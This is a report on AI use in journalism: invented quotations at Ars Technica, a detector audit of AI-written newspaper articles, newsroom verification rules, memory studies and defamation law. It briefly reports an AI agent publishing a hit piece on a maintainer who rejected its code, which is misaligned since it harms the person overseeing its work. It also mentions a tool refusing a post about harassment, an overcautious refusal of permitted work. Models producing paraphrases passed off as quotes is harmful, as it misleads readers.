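The Sun-Times removed the guide from its electronic edition and did not charge subscribers for that day's issue. It also changed its rules. The paper now has to state where licensed material comes from and must not present it as its own, and a new standards team reviews it together with newsroom editors. The Inquirer also removed the guide, but its editor, Gabriel Escobar, promised only that the paper was looking at ways to improve its vetting. Bell's rule is the more useful, because a label alone would have told readers that King Features had supplied the list and left the ten false titles in it. (Her apology needed a correction too, since she had named the wrong comics as coming from King Features.)

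### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent, and a blog post attacking him soon appeared under the agent's name. He described the incident on his own blog, and several news outlets covered it. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about it by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland on Friday, February 13.

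The Ars Technica article attributed passages to Shambaugh's blog that he never wrote. In one, he supposedly warned that AI agents could look into people's lives, write stories tailored to each of them and post these on the internet in large numbers. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica had not contacted him.

The site withdrew the article. In Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), published on February 15, the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed that "an AI tool" had generated the quotations, without naming the tool or explaining how its output got into the article. Edwards gave more detail on Bluesky the same day. *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, on the blog Pixel Envy, and Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, quote different parts of his statement, which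 together give this sequence:

1. Edwards, who was ill in bed with a fever, wanted to add material from a new post by Shambaugh to a draft from the day before.
2. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract exact quotations for his outline.
3. The tool refused to process the post because of a content policy. The post described harassment.
4. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
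5. Somewhere in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and took it for the words themselves.

Shambaugh had guessed at a different explanation. His blog blocks AI systems from collecting its text, so he thought the journalists had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations, and that it had made some up when it could not open the page. In Edwards's account, the model had the full text and reworded it. The block did not matter because he could open the page himself and paste in the text. Edwards is the better witness because he was there, although he was describing his own mistake while still ill.

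Either way, searching Shambaugh's post for each quotation would have exposed the error. Edwards could have done this when he moved the sentences into his draft and put quotation marks around them. Orland or an editor could have done it before publication, without knowing that anyone had used AI. This was much easier than checking the reading list, where a checker first had to wonder whether a book existed, because the article gave its source and anyone with a browser could read it.

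Shambaugh's post was accurate about what he had written, so the error arose between the post and the Ars Technica article. Most likely a model produced the paraphrase and a person put it in quotation marks.

Ars Technica already banned AI-generated material unless it was labeled and included for demonstration. Edwards insisted that he and Orland had written the article themselves and that he had wanted the tool only to list source material. A reporter can easily think that a rule about AI writing does not apply to taking notes. Fisher's note included a simpler rule, that direct quotations must reflect what the source actually said. This rule applies no matter how the reporter obtained the quotation.

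Fisher wrote that a review of recent work had found no further cases. Dupré reported that by the end of February Edwards no longer worked at the site, which had promised readers a guide to how it uses AI. Shambaugh worried that another AI agent searching for him might now find the false quotations in a reputable publication. The quotation that Fitzgerald invented for Maurice Jarre had gained respectable sources in the same way.

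### Counting AI-written articles in American newspapers

These two cases became known because somebody noticed them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2026) examines how common AI-written news is in about 186,000 articles that some 1,500 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The researchers ran each article through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each segment of a text, then labels the whole text human-written, mixed or AI-generated.

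Pangram labeled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9 percent mixed, about 9 percent in all. The researchers could not determine what AI had contributed to the mixed articles. Pachal reports in *The impact of AI on local journalism* that AI-generated copy makes up about 9 percent of the newspapers' output. That is too high, because it counts every article that contains some AI text, including those that people mostly wrote.

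The rate was 1.7 percent at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones. But a few heavy users accounted for much of the difference, and the rate at the typical small newspaper was under 3 percent. Weather reports had the highest rate of any subject, and reports on crime and war had some of the lowest.

Few of the flagged articles disclosed the use of AI. The researchers examined 100 by hand and found five that did. In another version of the paper, Russell and colleagues (2025) checked 200, each from a different newspaper, and found seven. Of those newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under certain conditions, and two prohibited it.

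All these numbers depend on Pangram, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The best evidence that it seldom mistakes human writing for AI comes from 5,029 opinion articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published before December 2022, when hardly any journalist could have been using ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.1 percent. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,000 newer articles, and it flagged about 17,000. It might do worse on formulaic local news than on polished opinion writing, but the test covered only opinion articles.

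Of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, however, GPTZero, a competing detector, labeled 108 human-written. Russell and colleagues think the two programs probably treat mixed texts differently, but that doesn't explain much, because they had left Pangram's mixed articles out of the sample and counted GPTZero's mixed verdicts as AI. One of the programs must be wrong about each of those 108 articles. Even if it is always Pangram, the share of fully AI-generated articles would fall only from 5.2 to about 4.1 percent, which would still support the finding that AI use is widespread.

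Detectors also miss AI text. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages, Pangram was more likely to stop flagging an article than to start flagging one. The true share of articles with some AI text could therefore be higher than 9 percent.

### What the error comparison measured

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Their best-known result, that AI-generated articles are 8.2 times as likely to contain hallucinated claims, is the ratio of these two numbers. The ratio is very imprecise because the second group had only five cases, and a standard calculation gives a range from about 3 to 20.

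The difference is too large to be chance, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers do not describe matching the two groups by newspaper or subject. A small paper without a copy editor may be more likely both to use AI and to print mistakes, and it would have printed some of those mistakes without AI. One outlet in the collection, the Argonaut, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters, so comparing it with a newspaper would not show what happens when a reporter starts using a chatbot. A fairer test would compare articles on the same subjects from the same newspapers, or give reporters identical material and let half of them use a model.

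The five percent figure for human-written articles is also suspiciously low. When Maier asked people whom newspapers had used as sources, they found errors in 61 percent of the stories. The researchers who reported the five percent figure worked from public records, so they probably missed many errors in both groups that a participant would have noticed. They also use the word "hallucination" for factual errors in the human-written articles, where it can only mean a mistake.

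Their examples show that the label covers errors with different origins. In one article, most of the quotations from a meeting of a local board of commissioners did not match the transcript, though many were close paraphrases. This seems similar to the Ars Technica case, and anyone with the transcript could have found the errors. Another newspaper wrote in an article about its own history that it still printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week. A model probably supplied that detail, and the staff must have known it was wrong.

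In a third example, it is harder to tell whether the error came from a person or a model. An article claimed that 52 percent of adult women in the United States are on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, when the real figure is 19 percent. The sentence begins "We know that", which sounds like a person speaking. If somebody did say it, the newspaper repeated that person's error, and a model may have reported the statement faithfully. The 41 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often models invent things, but it does suggest that many of these articles went out without a proper check.

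At the three national newspapers, much of the AI text seems to have come from outside the newsroom. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of their opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of their other articles. Guest pieces by politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while pieces by experienced columnists were almost never flagged. An editor who accepts an AI-written guest piece is in much the same position as the Sun-Times was with King Features, because any invented fact in it comes under the name of a supplier the paper trusts.

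### Turning press releases into stories with AI

Some publishers use language models openly and routinely. Newsquest, one of Britain's largest regional newspaper publishers, employs what it calls AI-assisted reporters. They put press releases and similar material into a tool based on a language model, then check and edit the story it drafts. The company argues that this gives other reporters more time for work that a model can't do, such as going to court or interviewing people in person.

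Pachal makes a similar case for American local papers. His example is a school board meeting, which would take a reporter several hours to listen to and write up. A model can reduce that to minutes, leaving the reporter time for more original work. Davies made much the same argument in 2008, when he suggested that newspapers print agency copy openly instead of paying reporters to reword it.

Drafting with AI surely saves time. The journalists in the Cardiff survey, who wrote several stories a day, would have benefited from a quick first draft. How much time a newspaper saves depends on what it did before. Pachal mentions that the community paper in his New Jersey town often republishes press releases from local businesses. A paper that pastes in releases unchanged saves no time by having a model reword them, and it risks adding errors.

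It is much less certain that publishers spend the savings on reporting. Pachal himself thinks it more likely that "the reporter no longer exists" and that an editor or owner publishes as many pieces as possible. He sees nothing wrong with that if the articles are informative and a person has checked them. That is a reasonable defense of AI-written local news, but not of the claim that AI frees reporters. At British newspapers before 2006, the number of pages rose far faster than the number of journalists, which also suggests that owners may prefer to use the savings to publish more.

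In the American audit, AI use was higher for weather and health than for crime and war, which fits the publishers' account of AI as a tool for routine work. But Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters whose recent articles Pangram had flagged several times. The flagged share of their work rose from zero before ChatGPT to 40 percent in 2025, and none of them disclosed using AI. In 2019, one of them wrote about plans for the Salton Sea, a shrinking lake in California, and named the official who had discussed them at a meeting on April 30. The same reporter's later, flagged article about the lake described a new state agency as "poised to lead the charge", a phrase that could have come from the agency's publicity. However, the researchers picked these reporters because they used AI heavily, and a few excerpts aren't enough to establish that their work as a whole had become less original.

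A publisher could settle the question for its own papers by tracing stories to their sources before and after it introduced the tool, using the Cardiff researchers' method. Counting AI-written articles can't settle it. If the publishers are right, each newsroom should produce more stories that began with a reporter's own work once it has the tool.

A reporter who uses a model to draft a story from a press release faces two kinds of error. The model may add something that isn't in the release, such as the greater certainty that Belem and colleagues found when models rewrote scientific findings in newspaper style. The reporter can catch this by comparing the draft with the release. If the release itself is wrong, that comparison won't reveal the error, and the reporter has to call someone or find the underlying document. This second check takes about as long as it did before AI, so a newsroom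 trying to save time is more likely to skip it.

Reporters who don't use chatbots may still print AI-written text, because press offices use chatbots too. Russell and colleagues found an article in the Calexico Chronicle that Pangram labeled human-written except for a quotation calling a grant for greener school grounds "an important step forward in our efforts to create healthier, more sustainable learning environments". The researchers think the source probably had AI write the quotation and then sent it to the reporter. They may be right, although press officers wrote in this style long before chatbots existed. Across the whole collection, 1,376 articles contained a long quotation that Pangram attributed to AI, and it had labeled 973 of those articles human-written. Some of these quotations will have been wrongly attributed to AI, since the program is less reliable on short passages. The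 others accurately reproduce what the source sent, even if nobody ever spoke the words.

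## Newsroom rules for checking, and their use with AI systems

News agencies and broadcasters have written rules for accounts that their own staff cannot vouch for. Some of these rules would work almost unchanged for an AI system, but others depend on a reporter who can phone somebody, wait for an answer and take the blame for a mistake.

### What AP, Reuters and the BBC require

*When is it OK to use anonymous sources* (Associated Press) requires AP reporters to attribute any disputable fact that the agency did not witness, gather or confirm itself. The attribution belongs in the same sentence as the fact. On the night of the Sago disaster, AP moved the attribution down to the third paragraph. Six weeks later, the agency announced an early version of its statement of values (Associated Press, 2006).

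Reuters' *Standards & Values* calls the agency's own journalist or camera "generally the best source on a witnessed event". The handbook previously said "always" (Reuters, 2008). The weaker word is better, because witnesses make mistakes too. For example, the man who mistakenly shouted that the Sago miners were alive had just found them. Reuters also tells its staff to try to disprove their stories as well as prove them, to be explicit about what they don't know, and never to write "sources" when they have only one.

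The Associated Press (AP) and Reuters are both strictest about anonymous sources. AP lets reporters use anonymous material only if it is factual and vital to the story, nobody will provide it on the record, and the source is reliable and has direct knowledge (Associated Press, 2024). A manager who knows the source's name must approve the material, and AP normally wants a second source. It makes a rare exception for an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question. But detail alone is weak evidence of accuracy, as the supposed nurse at Sago showed. Reuters also publishes news from a single anonymous source in exceptional cases, with special authorization.

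The well-known two-source rule is not universal. AP's statement has no general requirement for a second source when the first speaks on the record, and Reuters asks only for cross-checking "wherever possible". Governor Manchin, a named source in high office, would have satisfied AP. PBS, the American public broadcaster, is stricter and generally requires its producers to have at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before they include breaking news or a controversial claim. Manchin and Representative Capito would have looked like two such sources to anyone who did not ask how they knew.

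AP also has rules for secondhand material. Before repeating another outlet's anonymously sourced story, its reporters must try to get the information on the record or confirm it themselves. If they fail and AP uses the story anyway, they must credit the outlet and repeat its description of the source. AP's staff may never publish a press release in its original form, and must judge whether it is credible, add information from elsewhere and credit the release. The British Press Association's story about grown children and ant hills, which took all but one of its facts from an insurer's releases, would have broken this rule. *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources* reports that when AP tightened its rules for crediting other outlets, an editor added that it would also name them in corrections if their material turned out to be wrong.

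Under the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, staff should gather information firsthand where they can and be reluctant to rely on a single source. Internal notes from the 2000s, which became evidence in the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, show how its website staff applied this to agency copy. Under one BBC guide, staff could use a report from a single agency only with great care and clear attribution, but they could rely on a BBC correspondent alone, or on AP alone for a White House statement. Relying on AP makes sense for reporting that the White House made the statement, because AP has reporters there, but it doesn't help staff decide whether the statement is true.

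Another BBC note let staff run some stories on the word of the Press Association alone. If a single source proved wrong, they had to acknowledge the error in later stories for at least a couple of hours, but a reader who came back the next day would not have seen this. The BBC (2009) told staff that there could be no absolute rule about when to run a story. Its Africa editor, for instance, might know and trust the French agency AFP's correspondent in Senegal. But anyone who relied on a single source other than a BBC correspondent had to tell readers what it was. For serious allegations from unnamed sources, the BBC's director of editorial policy weighs the source's credibility and whether the accused has had a chance to respond, according to The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*.

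AP gives anyone it may portray negatively a reasonable time to respond, and if it can't reach them, the story must explain how it tried. Reuters warned in its older handbook that calling a company for comment might prompt it to announce the news first, but told reporters to call anyway.

When AP corrects a factual error, it has to use the word "correction", not a euphemism such as "clarifies" or "recasts". It tells readers and the editors who subscribe to its service, and asks subscribers who used the wrong information to carry the correction too. Reuters' older handbook divided mistakes into fatal, substantive and minor ones, and Reuters withdrew stories with fatal mistakes. A note at the top had to explain exactly what was wrong, and later updates could not replace the corrected version, so that clients would still see it.

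### How reporters check in practice

Reporters follow these rules unevenly. For *Verification as a Strategic Ritual* (2013), Ivor Shapiro and colleagues asked Canadian newspaper journalists how they had checked particular stories for accuracy. The journalists took most care over names, numbers and other small facts that they could easily look up. They were less thorough with larger, vaguer claims, unless a claim was defamatory.

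Journalists also have little time to check facts. Machill and Beiler (2009) observed 235 journalists in Germany and found that they spent about 11 minutes a day on checking. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Who's Your Source?* (2002) lists newsroom cuts and a faster news cycle among the pressures on sourcing. Its researchers had earlier found even more single-source reporting than punditry in coverage of the Lewinsky scandal.

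Shapiro and colleagues took their title from the sociologist Gaye Tuchman, who watched American reporters at work and published *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* in 1972. Reporters worked to deadlines, and a mistake could bring a libel suit or a reprimand. Tuchman argued that they protected themselves with routines, such as using quotation marks and including a statement from each side, that made a story look objective whether or not they brought reporters closer to the truth.

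In one of her examples, a senator claims that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check the claim, but he can confirm that the senator made it and quote the secretary of defense denying it. This protects the reporter from accusations of bias, but readers still don't know whether the claim is true. A reporter could follow AP's rules on attribution and response exactly and still produce this story.

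Still, a routine that protects a reporter from blame can also catch errors if it gives a different result for a false claim than for a true one. If an editor had phoned Cornell to speak to the food anthropologist in the summer guide, the editor would have learned that no such person worked there. Sending Scott Shambaugh the quotations and asking for comment would probably have revealed that they were invented. These checks work even if reporters make them only to protect themselves. Writing "the senator said" doesn't catch errors, because a reporter can write it just as easily whether the senator is right or wrong.

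Tuchman's argument also helps explain which errors survive. A reporter who mainly wants to avoid blame will check the spelling of a name, because a mistake would be embarrassing the next morning, but may not check a doubtful claim about a social trend, which may never cause anyone trouble.

AI products have similar rituals. Links make an answer look checked, but every AI Overview that Xu and colleagues examined had citations, including those with unsupported claims. A notice telling users to verify important information may protect the company, but it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because the same notice appears under both.

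### What an AI system would need to follow each rule

To prefer firsthand sources, an AI system has to find the document, recording or dataset an article is based on. Current agents can do this when the article identifies its source and they can access it. For the black plastic story, that meant reading the paper as well as CNN's report. Publishers and courts decide what else the agent can read, and someone still has to attend the hearings and test the products.

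Checking the original matters more when a quotation has been translated. Reuters gives its staff the example of a French politician interviewed by an American newspaper. If they translate the published quotations back into French, the result will almost certainly differ from what the politician said, so Reuters recommends fewer quotations and more reported speech. An assistant that answers a French user from such an article has the same problem. It could look for a recording in French, or paraphrase without quotation marks.

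An agent can check whether reports share an origin by following citations, reading agency credits and comparing texts. The strongest models already give less weight to copies that have been identified, but reworded copies are hard to detect, and newspapers can leave out agency credits, as the British papers in the Cardiff study usually did. Better information about where reports come from therefore depends largely on publishers. Even so, Reuters' ban on writing "sources" when there is only one would work as an instruction to an assistant, which should not write that several outlets have confirmed something if all of them cite the same ministry.

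Contacting a person is much harder to automate, though an agent can find an address and send an e-mail. The person has to be willing to answer a machine, and a user who wants a reply in seconds will not wait the reasonable time that AP gives people to respond. A company that many users ask about would also receive the same question repeatedly. News organizations avoid this by asking once and publishing the answer, and an AI company would need a desk that did the same. Confidential sources also need someone who knows their names, keeps them secret and is accountable for both. Even without these arrangements, an assistant can at least tell the user whether the articles it read include a response, and that it has not sought one itself.

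Marking unchecked claims should be one of the easiest rules for an agent to follow, since its software can record every page it opened. The agent can tell the user that a figure comes from a newspaper and that it did not open the report the newspaper cited. A note beside the claim is more useful than a general warning at the end. The New York Times' editors reached a similar conclusion about their al-Ahli coverage. But the wording needs testing, because a note that several reports came from one source led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject true claims as well as false ones.

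Such notes also have to stay intact when agents rewrite each other's work. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of the notes that agents store for later use, shows that qualifications gradually change as a model repeatedly condenses them. Storing the status of each claim in a separate field that the model cannot reword would probably be safer. Labels attached to summaries worked well in the test by Jiao and colleagues.

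PBS wants its producers to be able to name the source of every asserted fact and explain why that source is reliable. Reuters used to tell reporters to save and print an image of any web page they relied on, in case the page vanished. Software can keep such records more reliably than people can, storing the page, the time and the passage behind each claim. A record like this could have shown Benj Edwards, at Ars Technica, that the words in front of him were a paraphrase.

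People's recollections are a poor substitute for a log. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people which of their ideas and texts they had produced with a chatbot a week earlier. Participants made more mistakes about work that involved AI, especially if it had supplied only the idea or only the text. A newsroom that asks reporters to disclose their use of AI from memory will therefore get some wrong answers from honest people. The log also has to come from the software that runs the model, because a log the model writes afterward is another secondhand report. Someone still has to decide how long to keep the log and who may read it, particularly if it contains a user's private questions.

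Corrections depend most on institutions. Someone who asked an assistant about black plastic in October 2024 might have received a faithful summary of the *Chemosphere* paper. An assistant that searches again today can find the correction, but that person has no reason to ask again. To reach them, the AI company would have to record which answers relied on the paper, notice the correction and send a message. This is not technically difficult, although some users delete their conversations or copy the answer elsewhere. AP already includes corrections in the data that accompany its stories, where a program could read them. The company would also have to decide that it is still responsible for an answer it gave last year.

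### Rules written for AI systems

The 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, covers part of this. It ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking is based on truth, so a model that confidently repeated an error from a press release would have given the worst kind of answer, even if it reported the release faithfully.

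The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 comes closer to a newsroom's rules. In it, Anthropic asks the model to behave like a conscientious professional, which includes being honest about what it did and did not do and how confident it is. Reuters similarly tells its journalists to be explicit about what they don't know.

Written rules do not guarantee that reporters or models will follow them. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek drew overly broad conclusions more often than they did without that instruction. Alongside their 2025 study of AI assistants, the EBU and BBC published a toolkit for developers that describes what a good answer to a news question should contain and which faults need fixing. The toolkit may have helped, but they would need to repeat the study to find out.

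Adding more checks can also backfire. *Memory Is a Derivation* describes an experiment in which language models had to decide whether to accept stored notes that were valid. The researchers then gave the models four more statements to check with each note. The extra statements were all true and the notes had not changed, so the models should have accepted just as many notes.

| Model that did the checking | Valid notes accepted | Valid notes accepted with four extra checks |
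|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama | 97.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 2.6% |

Even Qwen became less confident about nearly all the notes, though it still accepted them. In another part of the study, models had the opposite problem and accepted unsupported notes more readily if the agent's history contained plausible-looking material on the same subject. A developer who turns a newsroom handbook into a long checklist should therefore test it on true claims as well as false ones. Running a separate check for each question might avoid the problem, but that would need testing too.

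Newsrooms have taken two main approaches to their own staff's use of AI: prohibiting most AI-generated material, or requiring staff to vet it. King Features and Ars Technica took the first approach, and both relied on writers to recognize and report what they had used. AP took the second, telling its staff in 2023 to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material. It also requires thorough checks on automatically produced content and wants the sources of the underlying data identified.

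AP's approach is better suited to the cases from 2025 and 2026. It treats a chatbot's output like a tip phoned in by a stranger. Under that rule, Marco Buscaglia could have asked a chatbot for summer books, but he would have had to look up all 15 titles before he filed. The rule also covers a reporter who uses AI only for notes, as Edwards did. It still depends on the reporter to look things up, and an ordinary fact-check would have to catch whatever the reporter missed.

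### Reading the summary before the source

Most of these safeguards end with a person comparing the AI's text with something, and that person's memory is less reliable than it feels. Psychologists have studied for half a century how information received after an event can alter what people remember of it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes how a witness to a crime involving a knife might later remember a gun because an AI interviewer asked about one. In the experiment, misleading questions from an AI interviewer created false memories in people who had watched a video of a crime.

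A summary can have this effect even if it contains no questions. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (September 2026) found that misleading AI summaries distorted memory of an event even among people who had watched it themselves.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested possible safeguards. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they had them read an AI-generated police report of it that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired participants' memory of the incident and changed how they judged it, particularly if they identified strongly with the police. Either actively looking for errors while reading the report or watching footage from an officer's body camera helped.

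*Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards' protection as partial in its conference abstract, although the journal abstract calls the safeguards "largely effective". An editor should probably plan for partial protection.

Not every experiment has found that summaries do harm. In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat*, people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Those who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the comparison groups, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. Misleading chatbots clearly increased false memories and also made people less confident in their accurate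 ones. With 180 participants in five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of summaries. Conversations may also distort memory more than summaries do.

Distrust of AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from its influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), 278 people judged products using both AI summaries and customer reviews. They ranked the summaries as less useful than the reviews and mostly sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them first, and they influenced even some people who had marked them as unhelpful. An editor who sincerely believes she never relies on the summary may therefore be wrong.

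Knowing the subject may not help a reporter check an AI draft either. Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people watch a video of a robbery and write witness statements with a GPT model's help. Those who were more confident that they had understood the events also trusted the model's text more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a reporter who feels sure of a story might look less closely at an AI draft of it.

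In the memory experiments, people learned about the event and then read the misleading text. The closest case in a newsroom is a reporter who sits through a council meeting and reads an AI-written account of it the next day. The reporter should check the account against the recording or notes taken at the meeting, because the reporter's memory may already include the account's mistakes.

When an editor reads a summary before its source, the main risk is probably that the summary will influence what she looks for, since she has no earlier memory of the source for it to distort. She can confirm every claim in the summary against the source and still miss an omitted caveat, because nothing in the summary points to it. For example, an editor checking the summary about the diabetes drug dulaglutide could have confirmed that it controlled blood sugar in the trial without noticing that it had no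 effect on body mass index.

There is little evidence on reading order. In a master's thesis with 36 participants, Profeti and Pinzauti (2026) found that AI summaries were most helpful for recognizing what was in a text when people read the summary first. That is a good reason to start with the summary if it is accurate, but starting with an inaccurate one might make readers remember its errors better. An editor cannot know whether a summary is accurate until she has checked it.

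For a contested or important story, it therefore seems wiser for an editor to open the source first and write down its main claims and limits before looking at the summary. The editor can then go through the summary with the source still open, looking for mistakes as the participants in Spearing and colleagues' experiment did. None of these experiments involved news editors, so this advice is an inference from witnesses, shoppers and students. The method also takes much of the time that the summary was supposed to save, so a newsroom could reserve it for stories in which a mistake would do real harm, as AP reserves its managers' approval for anonymous sources.

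## Who is liable for repeating a false report

Editors decide how strictly to enforce their newsroom's own rules, but they cannot opt out of defamation law. A person whose reputation is damaged by a false statement can sue an outlet that repeated it as well as the one that first made it. American courts, however, have protected newspapers that relied on a news agency, while English courts have been much less willing to do so. American judges are now deciding whether a company is liable when its chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime.

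### A congressman's liquor and the wire service defense

In the summer of 1930, The Tampa Morning Tribune printed two dispatches from Washington about Edward Dennison, a congressman who supported Prohibition and was charged with possessing liquor. One, from the agency Universal Service, named John Layne, "described as his secretary", as a second defendant. Layne sued the newspaper for $15,000, claiming this was untrue. He lost, and the Supreme Court of Florida's decision in *Layne v. Tribune Co* (1933) established what American lawyers call the wire service defense.

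The judges accepted the general rule that someone who repeats a libel is liable for it. But that rule presumes that people endorse what they repeat, and the judges thought that readers don't take an agency dispatch for the local paper's own work. Layne therefore had to show that the Tribune had been careless or reckless, or that the story had caused him some specific loss, and his complaint did neither. As a practical matter, the judges added, no newspaper "could afford to warrant the absolute authenticity of every item", or could verify each dispatch in advance and still publish promptly.

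Readers can make that allowance only if they know where the story came from. The Tribune's dispatches carried the agencies' names, but the British newspapers in the Cardiff study credited an agency for only 1 percent of their stories.

Half a century later, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts considered the cost of checking in more detail in *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette* (1985). In 1978 the police dug up Kenneth Appleby's property to look for bodies and found none. AP and United Press International both covered the search, and Appleby, who had convictions for kidnapping, rape and assault, brought about 94 lawsuits over false statements in the coverage. The court ruled for four newspapers that had used the agencies' stories. It reasoned that if papers had to verify agency copy, small ones would probably limit themselves to local news, while richer ones could afford to check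 or to fight in court.

Appleby replied that these four papers were close to his home and could easily have checked the report. That is a good point, but the judges worried that if papers had to check stories that were easy to verify, editors would have to guess which ones a court might later consider easy, and would leave some out to be safe.

Not every state recognizes the defense. Where it exists, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense*, a publisher generally has to meet four conditions:

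- The story came from a reputable news agency.
- The publisher did not know that it was false.
- Nothing in the story itself gave reason to doubt it.
- The publisher did not substantially change it.

The last condition is not fully settled. The Digital Media Law Project warns bloggers that they will probably lose the defense if they rewrite a story. But the Massachusetts judges saw no difference between reprinting an agency story and restating it accurately, so they protected four articles by the newspapers' own staff.

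The defense leaves most of the checking to the agency, which is usually closer to the facts. Appleby could still pursue his claims against the two agencies. But if the agency was not careless either, the person in the story may get nothing. The defense's conditions also give newspapers little reason to improve the stories they receive. A paper that reprints a plausible story untouched is safer than one whose reporter calls someone, hears a doubt and prints the story anyway.

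Press groups put more weight on the news that would go unpublished without the defense. In the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2019), 22 organizations urged a California court to adopt the defense, arguing that it matters most to small newsrooms. The organizations have an obvious interest in the outcome, but few small papers could send a reporter to Washington to check a dispatch.

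### The repetition rule in England

In England, repeating someone else's libel is "just as bad as making the statement directly", as Lord Reid wrote in a case reported in 1964 and quoted by the Court of Appeal in *Curistan v Times Newspapers Ltd* (2008). Under this repetition rule, a newspaper that reports a neighbor's claim that a man is a thief can defend the report as true only by proving that the man is a thief. Proving that the neighbor said so is not enough. Adding "allegedly" usually doesn't help, according to the Good Law Project's *Defamation law*.

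American law formally has nearly the same rule. But since 1974, plaintiffs have had to prove that the publisher was at fault, and trusting a reputable news agency usually doesn't count as fault. In England, a claimant must show serious harm to his reputation but doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless, so a newspaper that innocently reprints a false agency story needs a separate defense.

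One such defense covers fair and accurate reports of what politicians say in Parliament. Peter Curistan, a businessman in Northern Ireland, sued The Sunday Times over an article that combined a report of a speech by a member of Parliament, linking him to the Irish Republican Army's "dirty money", with the newspaper's own research into his companies. The High Court judge held that the defense covered the report of the speech, partly because readers could tell it apart from the rest. The newspaper had to defend its own findings separately.

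Courts have also sometimes protected neutral reports that one person has accused another. *Large Libel Models*, by the American law professor Eugene Volokh in The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that some American courts protect reports of serious charges made by a responsible, prominent organization against a public figure, but others reject this protection.

The English defense most relevant to verification protects publishers who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. In 2021 the aerospace engineer Bruno Lachaux won £120,000 from the publishers of The Independent, the i and the Evening Standard over false allegations, including that he had been violent toward his ex-wife, according to Inforrm's *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2021). The judge found that the Standard's publisher had believed its article was in the public interest, but that this belief was unreasonable,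 and criticized its "superficial and inadequate" efforts to investigate, according to 5RB's *Lachaux v Independent Print Limited*. Nobody had asked Lachaux for his side, which the judge called a mistake rather than a careful editorial decision, according to Press Gazette's *Independent, Evening Standard lose Lachaux libel case*.

In 2025 the High Court dismissed the actor Noel Clarke's libel claim against the Guardian, accepting the newspaper's defenses of truth and public interest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court dismisses high profile libel claim* describes the decision as a reminder of how much thorough investigation matters.

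English law therefore gives newspapers a reason to check a report by phone, which the wire service defense makes unnecessary. This better protects the person accused, but a newspaper may drop a true story because it can't prove it, and readers then miss the story without knowing it.

### An AI summary under the four conditions

A summary of a single AP story would meet the first condition. But most AI systems draw on a much wider range of sources, and Google's AI Overviews often cite Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. The Digital Media Law Project noted that courts had not yet considered how the defense applied even to automated news feeds, which copy stories without rewording them.

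An AI company would meet the second condition almost automatically, because no employee reads an answer before the user does. That makes the condition a poor test of care, though it starts to matter once somebody complains.

The third condition assumes that an editor reads the story and might notice something odd. A model can also detect some problems, such as contradictions between the pages it cites, which Xu and colleagues occasionally found in their study of AI Overviews.

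Avoiding substantial changes is the hardest condition for a summarizer to meet, because summarizers reword their sources. Under the Massachusetts approach, an accurate summary could still qualify for the defense. But no version of the defense would cover the claims that Xu and colleagues found were unsupported by the cited pages.

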